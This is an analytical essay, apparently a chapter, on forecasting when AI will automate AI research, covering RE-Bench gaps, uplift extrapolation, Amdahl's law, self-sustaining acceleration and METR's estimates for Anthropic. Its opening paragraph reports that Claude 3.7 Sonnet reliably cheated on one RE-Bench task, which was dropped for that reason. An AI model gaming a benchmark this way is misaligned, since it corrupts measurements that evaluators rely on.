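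One of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. They used five of the seven tasks, dropping one because models could succeed by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. The median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. They defined saturation as a score of 1.5, which would beat about 95% of the human runs. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6. The S-shaped curve they fitted to the record scores reached 1.5 sometime in 2026.

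They then listed what a system that saturates RE-Bench still could not do. Each gap leads to a strictly harder milestone than the one before, and the forecasters estimated how many months each gap would take to cross at the 2024 pace of AI progress. The table gives the median estimates of Lifland, Jurkovic and two professional forecasters from FutureSearch.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
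|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No externally provided feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the list missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

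The sums are rough because the medians of skewed estimates don't add up to the median of the total. In the full method, a simulation shortens these times as AI speeds up research.

### The gap for work without feedback

The third row matters most for contests. Crossing this gap means completing the same large software projects with only a vague description of the goal and no tests supplied. Lifland estimated that this would take six months, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 45 months. Jurkovic's interval was 0.5 to 18 months, and FutureSearch's was 1.7 to 58 months.

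Lifland built his estimate from three guesses:

1. In the RE-Bench results he used, an agent makes several attempts and the scoring function picks the best. Taking away this help and the scores along the way would set agents back by 1 to 18 months.
2. That change covers only 5% to 50% of the distance to work that is very hard to evaluate, so the full gap is 2 to 20 times as large. (The forecast gives the range as 2 to 10, but only 20 fits the 5% and reproduces the final result.)
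3. Agents that can already handle huge projects will have covered 50% to 90% of the distance, which leaves 10% to 50%.

Multiplying the three ranges gives 0.8 to 45 months, with a middle value of six. None of the three ranges comes from measuring work that has no score. Lifland wrote that progress on easily scored benchmarks had consistently surprised him, while the effect on real work had been smaller than he expected.

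The FutureSearch forecasters noted that agents in RE-Bench called the scoring function 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. Much of the agents' performance came from adjusting initial settings, which depends heavily on that function. The forecasters thought agents would no longer have this dependence by the time they reached the third gap. Their estimate was long mainly because real goals come from dozens of people whose preferences are unclear and keep changing.

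*Comments on AI 2027* objects more broadly that people are poor at listing the abilities a task requires, so they discover new gaps after AI systems cross the original ones. A reply accepts chess as a warning, since people once thought it would require general intelligence, but argues that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from superhuman coding. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027 Not So Fast* accepts the predicted date for saturating RE-Bench but disputes the rest of the forecast, arguing that a system could saturate the benchmark and still be very far from a superhuman coder in production.

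A contest win would be a worse starting point than RE-Bench, because contest programs are small and involve no machine learning. Starting from the July 2026 final, the three sums would put a superhuman coder in early 2030, spring 2029 and autumn 2032 at the 2024 pace of progress. At twice that pace, they would be spring 2028, late 2027 and summer 2029. The assumed pace affects these dates more than the whole feedback gap does.

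### What AI Futures uses now

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had stopped relying on a list of gaps. It now forecasts the arrival of an automated coder, an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters estimate the necessary capability in three ways and combine the results:

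- They extend METR's time horizons to the length that an automated coder would need. Nobody knows what that length is, and forecasters disagree about whether the trend will speed up.
- They extend coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. This is their preferred method.
- They extend the leading AI developer's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmarks.

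Uplift has an advantage over RE-Bench as a starting point because it already reflects any difficulty agents have with work that has no score. If agents struggle with such work, engineers gain less from them.

The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If U is the uplift now, U* the uplift of an automated coder, and d the doubling time, the wait is

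d × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, chose U = 2, U* = 20 and a doubling time of d = 5 months. That gives 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which points to May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027.

Those surveys are weak evidence. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the staff survey's small sample and question framing, and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers about such gains. The forecasters were encouraged that the three methods produced similar dates, but they chose the parameters for all three and acknowledged that they might have favoured their existing views.

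The table shows how the medians have moved. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's dates for an automated coder, and AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) gives Lifland's. The November figure comes from Zvi's newsletter post *Quickly, There's No Time*, which quotes the group's latest update. A superhuman AI researcher is a system that can take over all of AI research, including choosing what to study.

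| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| April 2025 | FutureSearch | Superhuman coder | 2033 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2030, previously early 2032 |
| November 2026 | Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, previously about 2030 |

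In November, the forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

### A fast part and a slow whole

An AI system that wins contests may be many times faster than a person at hill-climbing, but researchers also do other work. Amdahl's law therefore limits the overall gain. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

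1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

| Share of work that AI speeds up | k = 5 | k = 50 | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 4.2 | 14.5 | 20 |

Contest results are evidence only about k, the factor by which AI speeds up the work it helps with, and only for tasks that have a score. Anthropic's models achieve a k of about 50 on the company's training-code test. When AI helps with half of the work, raising k from 5 to 50 increases the overall speedup from 1.67 to 1.96. Keeping k at 5 but extending AI's help to 80% of the work increases the overall speedup to 2.8.

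The same arithmetic applies to the AI Futures milestone. An automated coder with an uplift of 20 would make research only 1.9 times as fast if coding took half of researchers' time. To turn a contest win into a date for faster research, a forecaster therefore needs a good estimate of s, which the contest doesn't provide.

### What the formula leaves out

Faster coding doesn't supply more computing power for experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. The illustrative team with 8 GPUs can still do only 32 training runs a day, however quickly AI writes its code. If every team in a company codes faster, they all wait longer for the same processors. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that a 50% gain in researchers'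 productivity would speed up progress in algorithms by only 15%.

AI could also ease this limit by choosing better experiments or finding bugs before a long run begins. Cunningham and colleagues report an inconclusive attempt to measure how well labour can replace computing power for experiments.

People can also end up doing more of a task when AI makes it faster. Suppose an engineer used to spend 20 hours a week writing 20 data checks and another 20 hours on work that AI can't speed up. AI now writes a check in 1.2 minutes, so the engineer asks for 200 checks, which take four hours. The week's work would have taken 220 hours with the old methods and now takes 24, so the engineer appears 9.2 times as productive. But if each of the 180 extra checks is worth only a tenth as much as one of the original 20, the week's output is worth 58 of the old hours, and the engineer is really 2.4 times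 as productive.

In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) asked separately about speed, or how much less time tasks take, and value, as a person's team or leadership would judge it. Extra work that adds little value may explain part of the difference between the twelvefold gains that Anthropic's employees reported in polls and the doubling that METR estimated for the company.

Experiments and extra work are both reasons to think the formula's answer is too high. Compounding could make it too low, because a faster research team produces a better AI model, which speeds up the team again.

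### When progress sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and METR researchers, worked out how strong this loop has to be before progress keeps accelerating without any growth in human labour or training compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires

r × e × c > 1

The three quantities describe successive steps around the loop:

- r is how much algorithms improve when research effort grows. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little training compute a given level of ability requires, has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort. They therefore set r to 1.
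- e is how much research effort grows when AI models gain one ECI point. This is the quantity for which they have almost no direct evidence.
- c is how much the ECI rises when algorithms improve. They estimate it at 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

The loop sustains itself if e is greater than 1/6.5, meaning that each ECI point adds more than about 15% to research effort. To estimate e, Cunningham and colleagues assumed that AI gave no gain in February 2025 and used the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers later reported. Models improved by 16 ECI points over that period, so each point added about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4), which is below the threshold. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high but that e has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

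A loop below the threshold can still have a large effect. At 9% per point, a gain of one point from outside the loop leads to about 0.56 of a further point, then 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. AI could therefore roughly double the pace of progress without making the acceleration self-sustaining, and the doubling would last only as long as people kept adding labour and compute.

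Skill at contest-like tasks is the kind that could cause a short burst. In one of the models, total efficiency A depends on two kinds of algorithm, and AI improves only the second:

1 / A = 1 / A₁ + 1 / A₂

If two parts of a process use equal resources and AI makes one of them 50 times as efficient, the whole process becomes 1.96 times as efficient, and further gains in that part add almost nothing. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. A GPU kernel that runs at half of the processor's maximum speed can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as in running trained models more efficiently, and less in designing new model architectures. They add that a system optimizing benchmarks might find a method, such as more efficient learning, that extends the gains to everything else.

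Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, expects compounding to have a much larger effect. She argues that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Her post and the September calculation by Cunningham and colleagues are only two months apart, but METR's study of Anthropic came out in between and covered unreleased models that the calculation did not include.

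The newer data could change the estimate of e. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the strongest internal model reported twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If that doubling were real and applied to all research effort, it would exceed the threshold as long as the two models were less than about 4.5 ECI points apart. It is doubtful that the doubling is real, since the reports came from informal polls, or that it applies to all research effort, since a person's own speed is only one input to research.

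### The dates as a test

If contest results predicted when research would speed up, their dates should correspond to the dates of the speedups. The table lists the main contest results alongside the evidence on Anthropic's pace.

| Date | Contests | Pace of progress at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI comes second in AtCoder's heuristic final | – |
| October 2025 | – | Benchmark scores begin to rise about 1.9 times as fast |
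| December 2025 | Sakana AI wins a four-hour heuristic contest | – |
| July 2026 | OpenAI wins the heuristic final | By METR's later account, models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold |
| August 2026 | – | Anthropic says AI has not doubled its pace |
| September 2026 | – | Anthropic's system card estimates a speed-up of at least 1.5 times |
| October 2026 | – | METR estimates a speed-up of about 2 times |

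Anthropic has a formal threshold for a dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra explains that progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that the automation of research must be a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its August risk report that its models had not reached this threshold, as Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Zvi gives a figure for September in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, citing the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Anthropic wrote in an investor filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

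METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July were already past the company's early-warning threshold. So two months after an AI system beat the best human contestants, Anthropic had not reported a doubling of its pace, but METR later thought one might have been under way.

Contests may overstate AI systems' research ability. By July 2026, these systems were well ahead of the strongest people at hill-climbing, yet Anthropic's researchers still directed most of the company's research, and the pace of that research had perhaps doubled. The agents whose papers the NeurIPS authors rejected also failed at choices that contests don't test.

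The other reading is that success in contests comes some time before success in research. Jurkovic found signs of such a lag when he compared clearly specified tasks with "messier" ones in METR's earlier data. On tasks that take people less than an hour, models reached a given success rate on the messier tasks about 15 months after reaching it on the clearly specified ones. On longer tasks, the lag was about 7 months. Counting from July 2026, those lags would put comparable success on messy work between February and October 2027. However, each lag is estimated from a single pair of models, and a messy coding task is still much easier to judge than a research question.

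The dates don't clearly support either interpretation. Anthropic's scores began to rise faster before any AI system had won a live AtCoder contest, so a win did not give early warning. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, so the part due to AI may have begun later. METR also measured Anthropic's pace, while a different company won the contest, and OpenAI has not published a comparable estimate of its own pace.

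If the lag between benchmark tasks and real work grows over time, forecasts that add a fixed interval to the benchmark's date will eventually be too early. Suppose the time horizon on benchmark tasks doubles every four months while the horizon on real work doubles every eight, and both start at one hour. Real work then reaches a four-hour horizon 8 months after the benchmark does, and a 16-hour horizon 16 months after. Adding the 8-month lag observed at four hours to the benchmark's date for 16 hours would give a forecast that is 8 months too early.

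Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this is happening. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which AI completes far shorter tasks on real work than forecasts imply. The length of tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart predicted. He blames benchmark design, because evaluators need tasks that a computer can mark as a success or failure, which favours clear-cut work.

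Naam gives strong reasons not to infer real ability from a benchmark chart, but his evidence of a slowdown is weaker. Four months is a short period, and researchers may give models harder tasks as the models improve, which would hold down success rates. Naam also uses little data from Anthropic, which has not released similar detail.

METR and Naam may both be right, because METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks and Naam's doubts concern work that isn't well specified. If they are, skill at tasks that come with a score is already speeding up the part of AI development that most resembles a contest, but its effect on the rest is uncertain. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data.

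OpenAI expects the remaining work to be automated soon, and aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. Cunningham and colleagues report that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

### How earlier forecasts fared

In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey on whether AI would speed up AI development. Respondents estimated the probability that effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on other questions, according to Cunningham and colleagues. METR's estimate for Anthropic in 2026 is a doubling in the growth of benchmark scores at a single company, so it doesn't settle that question, but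 it makes a threefold speed-up look more likely than either group thought.

Specialists also underestimated the acceleration. Zvi reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that Kokotajlo had given the recent pace of progress about a 4% chance.

Forecasts of single benchmarks have been both too low and too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified. The record on SWE-bench Verified was 72% when they made their predictions. Their median forecast for the end of the year was 88%, and the actual figure was 81%. Some had reasoned that companies optimize their models for this benchmark, and that scores tend to climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the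 curve.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the pace of the *AI 2027* scenario. Its November update, relying on METR's estimates, put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. The forecasters changed their dates only slightly in August, after AI systems had won both AtCoder finals. They changed them much more in November and named the METR report as the biggest single reason.
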